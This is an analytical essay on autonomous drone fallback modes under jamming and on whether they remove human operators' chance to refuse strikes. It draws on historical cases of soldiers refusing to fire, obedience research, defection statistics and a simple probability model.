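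Both armies have bought many fibre-optic drones. Russia mass-produced them and started using them much earlier than Ukraine, according to the Pulitzer Center. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's industry had concentrated on automating the last stretch of the attack, while Russia had scaled up fibre optics, a simpler solution that proved far more effective. Ukraine's defence procurement agency later opened its first tender for fibre-optic drones built to the ministry's specifications, as Delo.ua's *Захист від ворожого РЕБ* reported. CEPA found that fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield even as units like Volkov's adopted AI targeting.

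Armies also protect their links in other ways. The Zozulia, a heavy Ukrainian attack drone, takes commands by satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in the country, according to Farrell's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026). Russia has fitted long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, and Moroziuk's *Very difficult to defeat* (2026) describes their use against Kyiv. Ukraine's air force has recorded cases of operators steering Shahed drones towards cars and mobile air-defence teams, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026).

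The Shahed began as a weapon that flew to programmed coordinates. Russia later added a live operator, which created a late chance to refuse. It evidently thought the gain in accuracy outweighed any risk that the operator would hold back. The Shahed also shows that a link can make a weapon more dangerous to civilians if the operator is willing to chase them.

These purchases are evidence against the idea that fear of refusal drives drone design in this war, but they are much weaker evidence about other settings. Pilots attacking an enemy army may refuse so rarely that their commanders never think about it, while a ruler planning to use force against unarmed fellow citizens might worry about it a lot.

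### When jamming alone favours autonomy

The fibre-optic cable has drawbacks that could lead a designer to choose autonomy for reasons unrelated to whether operators might refuse. The drone has to carry the reel, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and a longer flight needs a heavier reel. The cable can also snag or break, which makes the drone useless. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, noted pictures of Ukrainian treetops littered with fibre. To reach a target 150 kilometres away, a small drone would need a satellite link, a chain of relays or some ability to continue without a link.

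A designer who cares only about jamming might move from target lock to target search. Suppose a jammer beside the target blocks commands within three kilometres, but the drone's camera can recognise a vehicle only within two. The pilot loses control before the camera can find a target to mark, so target-lock fallback does not help. The designer could improve the camera or protect the link, but letting the software search may be cheaper. The need to resist jamming can therefore justify autonomy over much more than the last 500 metres.

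Designers can also have a jammed drone search for targets without striking them. In a scenario Corbett proposed, jammed drones revert to tasks their unit has set in advance, visiting a list of areas and using onboard software to look for particular enemy equipment. When a drone finds something, it flies back towards its operator until the link returns, then reports the location so that artillery can attack. This preserves much of the value of an autonomous search while leaving the decision to strike to a person. Flying back to report takes time, so the method would work better against a parked missile launcher than a moving truck.

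### The reasons that armies and manufacturers give

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence cites jamming of satellite navigation and dense Russian air defences as reasons for using weapons that continue without a link. In the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) also attributes the spread of AI guidance to jamming, but considers full autonomy hardly desirable militarily. According to 24 Канал, a representative of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics gave another reason, that one operator can control more drones at once.

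Militaries use weapons that continue without a link in large part because they are short of people. CSIS found that Ukraine's central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more of them. Autonomous features also shorten training, in some cases to as little as 30 minutes. The Institute for the Study of War, drawing on a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, linked Russia's work on AI for drone swarms to a similar need for fewer operators and less training. Drones that need no pilot also keep people out of danger, since pilots on both sides have become prime targets.

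None of these officials, officers, manufacturers or analysts gives operator refusal as a reason for letting a weapon continue. The CSIS study comes closest, because it lists fatigue and psychological stress among human weaknesses. It treats stress as something that makes soldiers less effective, though a soldier under stress might well hesitate to kill. It also reports that in Ukrainian practice a person who can override the software still decides whether to attack.

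That absence is modest evidence about Ukraine. Its soldiers and manufacturers speak openly to outsiders about exhaustion, bad software and poor procurement, so some of them might have mentioned refusal if it had been a serious problem for drone units. It is much weaker evidence about Russia, where public information comes largely from wreckage, Ukrainian officials and state media. Any government that wanted to guard against refusal would also have good reason to talk about jamming instead.

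The stated reasons are still enough to explain the weapons described here, including the drones deliberately flown without a link. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, and a test of whether software can attack alone has to leave the operator out.

A design choice that neither jamming nor a shortage of operators could explain would be stronger evidence that someone wanted to keep operators from refusing. One example would be software that ignores an abort command received over a working link. Another would be a drone that continues its attack after losing contact, even though its owner expects to use it only where nobody can jam it.

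## When people refuse to fire, and whether distance changes it

Armies and manufacturers do not mention operator refusal when they explain why their weapons continue without a link. Refusal could still matter to a ruler who expects to use force at home, if soldiers do refuse and their refusals have consequences. Soldiers and police facing crowds of their compatriots have held their fire many times. Rulers have often fallen soon afterwards, although it is hard to tell how far the refusals caused this. There is much less evidence about people who operate weapons from a distance. In the best-documented case, an American drone pilot refused at a briefing before take-off, and the strike went ahead without him.

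### Ways of not firing

When someone openly refuses to fire, their superior knows whom to punish and replace. Soldiers can protect themselves by quietly aiming over people's heads, arriving late or faking a fault, but these refusals stay out of the records, so nobody knows how common they are. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical Second World War battle. The historian Roger Spiller concluded in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data behind this figure, but people still quote it as proof that most soldiers are reluctant to kill.

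Soldiers may also refuse an order because they believe it is unlawful. Many armies require them to refuse if the illegality is obvious. They usually do so openly, because they want the reason on record and may have to defend their refusal in court.

Political scientists mostly study collective defection, in which a whole unit or army stops obeying, but they define it in different ways. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, counted only soldiers who leave the state's forces and side with the opposition. Other researchers include armies that stay in their barracks. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated the types of defection and found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and switching sides are more likely when the opposition uses violence. If they are right, a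 ruler facing unarmed protesters should worry more about soldiers who stay put or do the job badly than about soldiers who join the other side.

### Xu Qinxian, May 1989

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops into Beijing to impose martial law in response to the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, and on May 18 his superiors had told him to send 15,000 of its troops into the capital by May 20, with weapons and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles.

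The details come from a six-hour recording of his court-martial, which first appeared online on November 25, 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The trial took place on March 17, 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). In Human Rights in China's translated transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu told the court he had called the protests a mass political movement that the leadership should handle mainly by political means. If it had to use force, he had said, the police should be enough. In a battle the lines are clear, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He agreed he had warned that carrying out the order might make someone a "sinner of history".

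When Xu heard what the assignment was, he could have pleaded illness, but he objected in front of his superiors and told them that the people who had appointed him could also dismiss him. They insisted that the order still had to go through him as commander, so he rang his army's political commissar on a secure line, passed on the order and said that he would not command the operation. At the trial he said that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally was unwilling to take part.

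His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and asked the court to treat it more leniently than obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion. The prosecutor answered that Xu had passed the order on only under pressure, and that an army commander who refuses to command is insubordinate. Xu received five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* describes as relatively lenient.

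Despite Xu's refusal, the 38th Group Army went into Beijing under another commander. On the night of June 3 and in the days that followed, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around the square, and the leadership stayed in power.

The prosecution nevertheless treated his example as dangerous. As evidence of harm, it read out foreign news reports that the commander of the 38th had refused orders, along with leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy. At the trial, Xu had good reason to play down his defiance, and the prosecutor to exaggerate it. They disagreed, for example, over whether Xu had questioned the Communist Party's authority to issue the order, but both accepted that he had refused to lead the operation and had passed the order on.

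### Leipzig, October 9, 1989

Four months later, many people in the East German city of Leipzig feared a massacre like the one in Beijing. Opponents of the communist government had been marching there on Mondays. *9 October in Leipzig*, an online history of the protests, recounts that on October 6 a local newspaper printed a letter in which the commander of a workers' militia unit threatened the protesters. The following Monday, about 70,000 people marched around the ring road, and some 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for them. Soldiers with machine guns and tanks stood by, according to the German broadcaster DW.

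The forces at the main railway station were ready to break up the march. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the Leipzig police chief suggested pulling back when he saw how many people had come, and local officials could not reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, in Berlin. No order to intervene came from the capital. The acting local party leader and the police chief let the march go ahead, and the security forces withdrew. Egon Krenz, who soon replaced Honecker, later claimed to have given the order not to intervene.

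Nobody at Leipzig seems to have received a final order to shoot, although the story is often told as one of men who refused. The commanders on the spot had wide discretion. When they lost contact with the top of the government at the decisive moment, they took the silence as a reason not to attack and held back, as a drone with a permission rule and a return program would. Their instructions did not force them to do this, and more aggressive commanders might have taken the same silence as permission to fire.

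West German television carried news of the peaceful march to the rest of the country. Honecker's colleagues in the party leadership, worried that his hard line would bring them all down, pushed him out on October 18. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests against the government of President Andry Rajoelina began in Madagascar on September 25, 2025. At least 22 people had died and more than 100 had been injured by the second week of October, according to UN figures that Rajoelina disputed. On October 11, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks outside the capital and urged the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot", DW reported. The soldiers clashed with gendarmes, the military police whom protesters accused of several of the killings, and then drove into the city to join the crowd.

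The next day CAPSAT claimed command of all the country's armed forces and installed a new military chief, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). By Monday the president had reportedly fled (DW's *Madagascar*, 2025). On Tuesday, October 14, the unit's leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that a council of officers would take over the president's role, according to Money for Madagascar (2025), a charity that works in the country.

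The refusal had become a seizure of power within three days. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* calls it "full defection" when an entire institution withdraws its cooperation and tries to replace the ruler, and warns that the results for democracy and human rights are uncertain. CAPSAT had also played a major part in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power, as RTHK's *Madagascar president says attempted coup under way* (2025) noted.

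CAPSAT is also an odd example of refusing to fire, because it handles the army's personnel, administration and technical services. The gendarmerie had done most of the repression, and it is not clear that anyone had ordered CAPSAT to shoot. CAPSAT mattered because it could put armed men and vehicles on the protesters' side. A drone crew that simply declined to strike would deprive the ruler of one weapon but would not protect the protesters from the others.

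### Bahrain, where the troops obeyed

In Bahrain in 2011, the security forces attacked protesters and the ruler stayed in power. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, like most of the population, while the royal family is Sunni and had recruited many of its soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) treats Bahrain as an example of a ruler who had chosen troops with few ties to the people they might have to attack. Neighbouring monarchies also sent forces to support the government that March, so the obedience of Bahrain's own forces was only part of the reason the ruler survived.

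### Whether defection brings rulers down

The most quoted figure on defection comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. The paper counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Defection meant that security forces systematically failed to carry out orders on a large scale, so a lone objector like Xu would not count.

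Stephan and Chenoweth reported that defections made success 46 times more likely among 94 nonviolent campaigns. The 46 multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the probability of success. Suppose, leaving partial successes aside, that nonviolent campaigns without defections succeed once for every two failures (33 percent). Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure (96 percent), which roughly triples the chance of success. The estimate is likely to be imprecise, since the model used nine variables to explain the outcomes of only 94 campaigns.

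Defection occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without it. Defection had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

This line of research is now disputed. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a book with the same title as the article, argued that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed it and found misreported results and conclusions that changed under modest, reasonable alterations to the models. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they posted a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence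 works better than violence, so it does not directly refute the link between defection and success, but it is a reason not to rely on the figure of 46.

Croissant and colleagues asked a narrower question, closer to a ruler's worry about obedience. They looked for "endgames", crises in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded that an authoritarian ruler go, the police failed to contain them and the ruler needed the army. They started with campaigns of at least 1,000 people and removed those that had met little repression, which left 40 cases between 1946 and 2014. The table below adds up the outcomes they recorded. A "loyalty shift" means that the army declined to use large-scale force, whether it stayed in barracks or openly backed the protesters.

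| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) |

Rulers were more likely to fall if their armies shifted loyalty, but an obedient army offered surprisingly little safety. Within a year, 87 percent of rulers whose armies shifted loyalty were gone, compared with 63 percent of those whose armies attacked the protesters. Rulers in the second group often fell because their own allies abandoned them. The gap is also small for so few cases. If the army's choice between force and a loyalty shift made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

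What came next differed much more. Four-fifths of the loyalty shifts led to a transition to democracy within three years, compared with about a quarter of the crackdowns. But countries where armies hold back may differ in other ways that favour democracy. Croissant and colleagues found, for example, that armies with a record of abuses were more likely to attack protesters, perhaps because their officers feared prosecution under a new government.

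Defection can result from a regime's weakness as well as cause it. Soldiers who expect the government to lose have reason to defect to avoid being on the losing side, a pattern Dworschak calls bandwagoning. East Germany fits this pattern well. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not rescue the government, so a commander who ordered a massacre might soon have had to answer for it. In a case like this, the weakness that leads soldiers to defect would probably have brought down the ruler anyway. A very large protest can also cause both outcomes, by discouraging the soldiers and persuading the ruler's allies to give up.

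The statistics cannot separate these explanations. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether defections happened at any point before a campaign ended, but not whether they came before the turning point. They acknowledged that they therefore could not show cause and effect. Croissant and colleagues studied only crises in which the ruler was already in serious trouble, which makes their cases more alike but also means most of the rulers were likely to fall.

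Large-scale refusal plausibly brings down rulers who are already weak but rarely topples strong ones. It also spares the people who would have been shot. Honecker might have lost power that autumn even if his forces had opened fire in Leipzig, but many of the people on the ring road would have died first.

### Milgram's two kinds of distance

Unlike an operator watching a screen, the soldiers and police in these crises were mostly close to the people they might have shot. Discussions of how distance affects obedience usually start with Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. Each participant believed he was helping with a study of learning. He asked another man, the "learner", questions and, for every wrong answer, pressed a switch that seemed to give the man an electric shock. The shocks rose in steps to 450 volts, and an experimenter told anyone who hesitated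 to continue. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks.

Milgram moved the learner closer in a series of variations, each with 40 participants. When the learner was in another room and could only pound on the wall, 65 percent of participants went all the way to 450 volts. When they could hear his voice, 62.5 percent did. The share fell to 40 percent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 percent when the participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock.

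He also moved the experimenter away. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, just over 20 percent of participants obeyed to the end, compared with 65 percent when he stayed. Some quietly evaded his orders, telling him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the lowest shock. This was much easier when nobody in authority could see the switch.

A drone operator's situation only partly matches either series. The operator may be thousands of kilometres from the target and unable to hear anyone there, but can see the people, which Milgram's participants could not do when the victim was behind a wall. The person giving the orders may be in the same room or watching the same video. Milgram's results suggest that a distant victim and a nearby authority would favour obedience. A pilot in a dugout who takes orders by radio can evade them more easily, unless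 a commander is also watching the drone's video.

How a crew divides its work may also matter. In another variation, the participant did a secondary task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. A drone strike takes several people, and most of them never press the button that releases the weapon.

Later work gives good reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. Gina Perry, a psychologist who examined Milgram's archive for *Behind the Shock Machine*, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues (2020) then analysed records of what participants had believed and found that, in 18 of the 23 variations, those who fully believed the learner was in pain stopped at a lower voltage on average than those who did not. Some of the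 apparent effect of distance could therefore come from differences in belief, since it is easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall.

The psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy percent of participants were willing to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version. This supports the finding that many people obey, but Burger did not vary the distance. No laboratory study of volunteers can reproduce a military crew's training, loyalty to comrades or the punishment they might face for disobeying.

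### What drone crews do

Crews of large American drones may watch the same person for days before a strike, seeing them eat, work or play with their children. This could make killing harder because the target becomes familiar, or easier because the crew becomes more certain that the target is an enemy. An article about Predator and Reaper crews on the US Air Force Reserve Command's website mentions only the certainty, saying that long missions let crews study a target in depth and make sure that it is hostile.

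Drone crews seem to feel the effects of their work. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found 4.3 percent reported symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was below the 10 to 18 percent they cited for troops returning from deployment, which suggests distance gives some protection. But distress after a strike is poor evidence of refusal, since a crew member may be distressed because they carried out the order.

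Aborted strikes are not good evidence of refusal either, because a controller may have ordered the abort. The same Air Force article, as published by Air Combat Command, describes two ways to stop an attack after the order to strike. Before the crew releases the weapon, the controller directing the strike can halt it until the legal conditions or the limits on civilian harm are met. After release, if the scene changes, the controller can order the sensor operator to move the guiding laser so that the weapon lands where it will hurt nobody.

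In both cases the crew is following an order. With the truck beside the farmhouse, a pilot who turns away because a family has just got in may be doing what the commander would want. It becomes a refusal if the commander has seen the family and still orders the strike, and the pilot turns away. The sensor operator could move the laser against orders as easily as on orders. A reluctant operator could also report a possible child at the edge of the picture and let the controller call off the attack, which would then be recorded as an ordinary abort. Even a full count of aborted strikes would therefore not show how many were refusals.

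The clearest account of a remote operator refusing an order concerns Major Richard Rynearson, who flew Reapers from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. The newsletter writer theiceman, in *Trump Says Urging Troops to Refuse Illegal Orders Is "Sedition"*, reconstructed it from Rynearson's public statements and from military records he had posted online. At a briefing in 2011, Rynearson learned that his squadron's mission was to kill an American citizen outside a war zone. He refused immediately because he believed the killing would violate the constitutional right to due process.

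At first his commanders left him off the schedule for that mission. A new commander then ordered him to take part, and on September 23 put the order in writing. Rynearson refused in writing. The Air Force suspended his security clearance and gave him an office job, but it never charged him with disobeying an order. A review in 2012 found that his refusal raised no security concern, and he got his clearance back. By his account, he returned to flying before retiring in 2016.

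The mission went ahead without him. Rynearson has not named the target, but the dates point to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda figure whom a US drone killed in Yemen on September 30, 2011. Like Xu, Rynearson objected in a meeting room, after hearing what the operation was but before it began, and both operations continued under someone else. Neither man needed to see a potential victim to refuse. Rynearson has also said that he had done things in combat that he considered immoral, and had not hesitated because he understood them to be legal. His case is therefore evidence that remote operators can refuse on legal grounds, but it is little help in judging whether watching a person on a screen makes an operator hold back.

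Other evidence suggests that watching people on camera often fails to restrain operators. In February 2010, an American helicopter attack killed 23 Afghan civilians in a convoy that a Predator crew in Nevada had been following for hours. According to *US Slams Drone Jockeys for Killing Afghan Civilians* (Doig, 2010), the US military blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" conduct. The crew had far longer to study the vehicles than most soldiers get before opening fire, but still gave a misleading account of who was in them.

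In the Kherson region of southern Ukraine, pilots of small Russian drones have chased individual civilians they could see clearly on their screens. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that these attacks were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity. The evidence included videos of the attacks that had circulated online. Those videos are a skewed sample, because pilots who turned away had no reason to post their footage, but they show that a pilot can be cruel from a distance while seeing the victim clearly.

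On balance, this evidence suggests that remote operators usually obey and rarely refuse openly, but it is too limited to show how much of that is due to distance. The soldiers in Leipzig and Beijing were facing their own compatriots, while most drone crews have attacked foreigners or enemies in a war, and that alone could explain the difference. The target Rynearson refused to help kill was a fellow American, which may be significant.

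Distance removes some of the pressures that stopped the forces in Leipzig. Protesters there outnumbered them by almost nine to one, and activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence. A crew watching the same crowd from a distant control room would not fear being overwhelmed, and nobody in the crowd could talk to them. The crew might still refuse to fire because they thought the order was wrong or expected the government to fall.

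There seems to be no comparably detailed public account of an operator who was watching a target, received an order to strike and refused. Late refusals may be very rare, or they may seldom become public. Militaries keep most strike video secret, and a pilot who refuses by pretending to have lost the target leaves no record of the refusal.

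## Whether fallback removes the last chance to refuse

Even if late refusals are rare or go unrecorded, fallback autonomy could still take away the chance to make one. The claim that it removes the last human refusal rests on four premises:

1. After launch, a person can still decline to carry out the strike.
2. That person knows things that the crew did not know at launch.
3. Losing the link ends that person's chance to decline.
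4. Fallback autonomy turns the loss of the link into a strike.
5. Therefore, fallback autonomy removes the last human refusal.

### Testing the premises

An operator can refuse after launch only if the weapon still has a link and a way to stop the attack, and the operator has enough time to use it. Nobody could have called off the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, or the Bakhmut drones after they cut their own link.

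The law requires attackers to call off or pause an attack, as far as they practically can, once it is clear that the target is not a military one or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. A pilot who disobeys an order by sparing the family in the truck may therefore be doing what the law requires. According to the ICRC, instructions issued in advance do not satisfy the duty to stop an attack on their own. It adds that the law may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using one is feasible, over an autonomous weapon that does not.

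The operator late in the flight is often the same pilot who launched the drone, but with a more recent view of the target. A truck's legal status can change during the flight. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army takes over a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, and the vehicle is a lawful target only while it carries them. People's status can change too, and the ICRC (2026) warns in a working paper that autonomous weapons could strike soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

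An operator can watch a scene without understanding it. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A former drone sensor operator told Coffee or Die magazine that several people had watched every strike he took part in, and that he was stunned by the children's deaths. An Air Force review later found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the strike.

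Some refusals do not depend on late information. Xu and Rynearson both objected to the order itself, before anyone could see a target. The chance to refuse late matters most to someone who accepts the order but would balk at what the camera shows.

An operator who loses the link can no longer refuse the strike unless the link comes back in time. An operator who expects jamming could call off the attack before losing the link. A drone with fallback autonomy will, by definition, still attempt the strike after the link is lost, although it may miss or an enemy may shoot it down.

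The premises support only a narrower conclusion, that fallback autonomy removes the latest of several chances to refuse, and only on flights that lose their link. The commander, the programmer, the engineer and the pilot could all have refused before launch.

### How many refusals are lost

A simple formula helps to show how much difference this makes. Let p be the chance that someone refuses before launch, q the chance that an operator with a working link refuses after launch, and l the chance that the link fails before the operator has decided. Let c be 1 if the weapon continues without its link and 0 if it breaks off. Then:

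P(strike) = (1 − p) × [(1 − l) × (1 − q) + l × c]

The part before the brackets is the chance that the weapon takes off. The first term inside the brackets covers flights that keep their link and whose operator does not refuse. The second covers flights that lose their link and strike anyway.

Suppose crews refuse 5 percent of orders before launch, operators refuse 20 percent of strikes after launch, and the link fails on 30 percent of flights. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates.

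| Situation | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|
| The link never fails | 0.76 |
| The link fails on 30 percent of flights and the weapon returns | 0.532 |
| The link fails on 30 percent of flights and the weapon continues | 0.817 |
| The link always fails and the weapon continues | 0.95 |

Crews refuse 50 of 1,000 orders before launch. Drones take off on the other 950, and 285 lose their link. Operators call off 133 of the 665 that keep it and let 532 strike. If the drones without a link return, those 532 are the only strikes. If they continue, the 285 also strike, for a total of 817.

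If the link had held on the 285 flights that make up the gap between 532 and 817, operators would have called off 57 strikes and let 228 go ahead, so only 57 of the flights are lost refusals. Programming the drones to return would prevent those 57 strikes, but also the 228 that operators would have carried out. Because the second group is four times as large, even a commander who fully trusts the operators might still program the drones to continue.

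If the link always fails and the weapon continues, as with the Bakhmut drones, only the 5 percent who refuse before launch can prevent a strike. A weapon that returns instead would never strike, so an army facing heavy jamming would find it useless.

The formula assumes that the link is equally likely to fail whether or not the operator would have refused. That may be wrong in either direction. Jammers often protect military equipment, so links might fail most often near targets that operators are willing to hit. But the link tends to be weakest in the final dive, when the operator can see most and may have the best reason to abort. Suppose it fails on 60 percent of the flights that the operator would have aborted and on 22.5 percent of the rest, which averages 30 percent overall. The chance of a strike by a weapon that continues without its link then rises from 0.817 to 0.874. If a superior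 cut the link every time an operator was about to abort, and it never failed otherwise, the chance would reach 0.95 even though only a fifth of flights lost their link.

The formula also assumes that crews are just as willing to launch a weapon that continues after losing its link as one that returns. Crews who know that a drone may strike without them might be more careful. They would have to refuse about 12 percent of orders before launch, instead of 5 percent, to bring the chance of a strike back down from 0.817 to 0.76.

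Finally, the formula covers a single attempt, and a commander whose drone returns can send another. If the second attempt had the same odds, the chance of at least one strike would rise from 0.532 to about 0.78. But a crew would have to agree to launch again, and if the link held, they would get another look at the target.

### Sixty operators or four launchers

The number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs also matters, though less directly than it first appears. One ruler might need 60 operators to fly one drone each, while another needs four people to launch 15 drones each. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 4.6 percent (0.95^60) for the 60 operators and 81 percent (0.95^4) for the four launchers.

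However, the average share who refuse is 5 percent in both cases, so on average three of the 60 drones stay on the ground. With 60 operators, more than six refuse only about 3 percent of the time. With four launchers, the ruler usually loses nothing but has almost a one in five chance of losing at least 15 drones. A ruler who cared only about the average number of drones in the air would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

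The number of people matters when one refusal can influence others. With 60 operators, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one refuses, and others might hear about it. With four launchers, the chance of a refusal is 19 percent. Xu's refusal did not stop his army from entering Beijing, but protesters in the square were soon handing out leaflets about him.

Imitation can then widen the gap. Suppose everyone first decides alone, with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If anyone refuses, the others hear about it, and each then has a 20 percent chance of refusing too. On average, about 23 percent of the 60 operators would refuse, but only about 8 percent of the four launchers, because usually none of the four would refuse at first.

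A small group is also easier to screen. A ruler could choose four people from among relatives or close allies, pay them well and watch them closely. If each then had a 1 percent chance of refusing, all four would obey 96 percent of the time. Finding 60 people that reliable would be much harder, and even then all 60 would obey only 55 percent of the time.

Fallback autonomy alone does not reduce the number of operators needed from 60 to four, because people still have to launch the drones, and with target-lock fallback someone has to select each target. Target-search fallback makes it easier to manage with a few people, because nobody has to stay with each drone until it finds something to attack.

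### The Minuteman missile and the crew that will not turn its keys

American nuclear planners dealt with the problem of a single refusal long ago, while keeping people in the process. Two-person crews in underground control centres can launch the Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile in service since the early 1960s, but only the president can authorise a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that both officers have to turn their keys together, at switches 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. This counts as one vote to launch, and a second has to come from another control centre or from an aircraft.

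Each control centre is responsible for ten missiles, and five centres make up a squadron, according to Nuclear Companion. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, had backup responsibility for 40 missiles beyond his crew's own ten, the National Park Service notes in a biography. A crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, and two different votes are enough to launch them, according to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*.

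A single crew cannot launch a missile alone, and if it tries to block an authorised launch, several other crews can override it, as Wiese explained in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force. If every crew in the missile field were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles instead. The Air Force also screens its crews for people who might launch without orders and for those "less likely to turn keys when ordered".

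Suppose again that each officer has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. A two-person crew would then fail to vote almost 10 percent of the time. But if any two of a squadron's five crews can launch the missiles, a launch is prevented only if at least four crews fail to vote. That would happen about once in 2,400 times, even without the aircraft. It would be much more likely if the crews all had the same reason to doubt the order.

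The Minuteman system makes a single refusal ineffective by having other people available to launch. If four of a squadron's five crews refused, though, the Air Force would at least have to rely on its aircraft. A drone with fallback autonomy needs nobody once it has lost its link, so no number of unwilling operators can stop it after that.

Minuteman crews also have no chance to refuse after launch. They would finish their work in under five minutes, and nobody could recall the missiles during the roughly half-hour flight that followed. The Air Force wanted to be sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a government's desire for dependable launches does not by itself show that it fears refusal for any other reason.

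### Weapons that nobody could ever recall

Artillery shells and many missiles also can't be recalled, which raises the question of what is new about fallback autonomy. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller gives examples of older weapons that even search for their own targets. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine by sonar can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which then searches for any submarine within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired a torpedo at any Soviet one that came close enough. These weapons suggest that killing by autonomous drones is less new than Castellanos-Jankiewicz claims in describing it as the start of "a new regime of violence".

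How much a late decision would add depends on how long the weapon travels, whether it searches for a target, and what can change before it strikes. The table compares several cases, assuming that drones fly at 100 kilometres an hour.

| Weapon | Time with nobody able to intervene | Does it search for a target? | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell fired from 20 km away | About a minute | No | People enter or leave the area where it will land |
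| Drone that loses its link 500 m from a marked truck | 18 seconds | No | Someone gets into the truck |
| Drone that loses its link 150 km from its programmed coordinates | 90 minutes | No | The truck leaves and other people arrive |
| Drone that loses its link 150 km from an area it is to search | 90 minutes, plus the search | Yes | Other vehicles enter the area |
| Mark 46 torpedo | Several minutes | Yes | Another submarine comes within range |

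The objection holds for the drone that is 500 metres from the truck. Its pilot saw the target 18 seconds before impact. A pilot who can stop the drone until then has more chance to refuse than a gun crew 20 kilometres away, which may never see the target.

The objection is much weaker for long flights and searches. Ninety minutes is enough time for the soldiers to drive away and a family to stop at the same spot. The type of target also matters. There are few civilian submarines for a torpedo to hit by mistake, but the ICRC warns that a weapon looking for the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers use could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

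States have sometimes restricted weapons that remain dangerous after their users lose control of them. In 1907 they agreed that unanchored contact mines at sea had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Most states later banned landmines that a person can set off. These rules suggest that the long history of weapons nobody can recall is a poor argument for accepting every new one.

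### Heller's case against the idealised human

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist, one who sees the situation accurately, thinks rationally, controls fear and anger, and acts on good judgement. Heller draws on decades of psychological research to argue that real people in combat often do none of these things.

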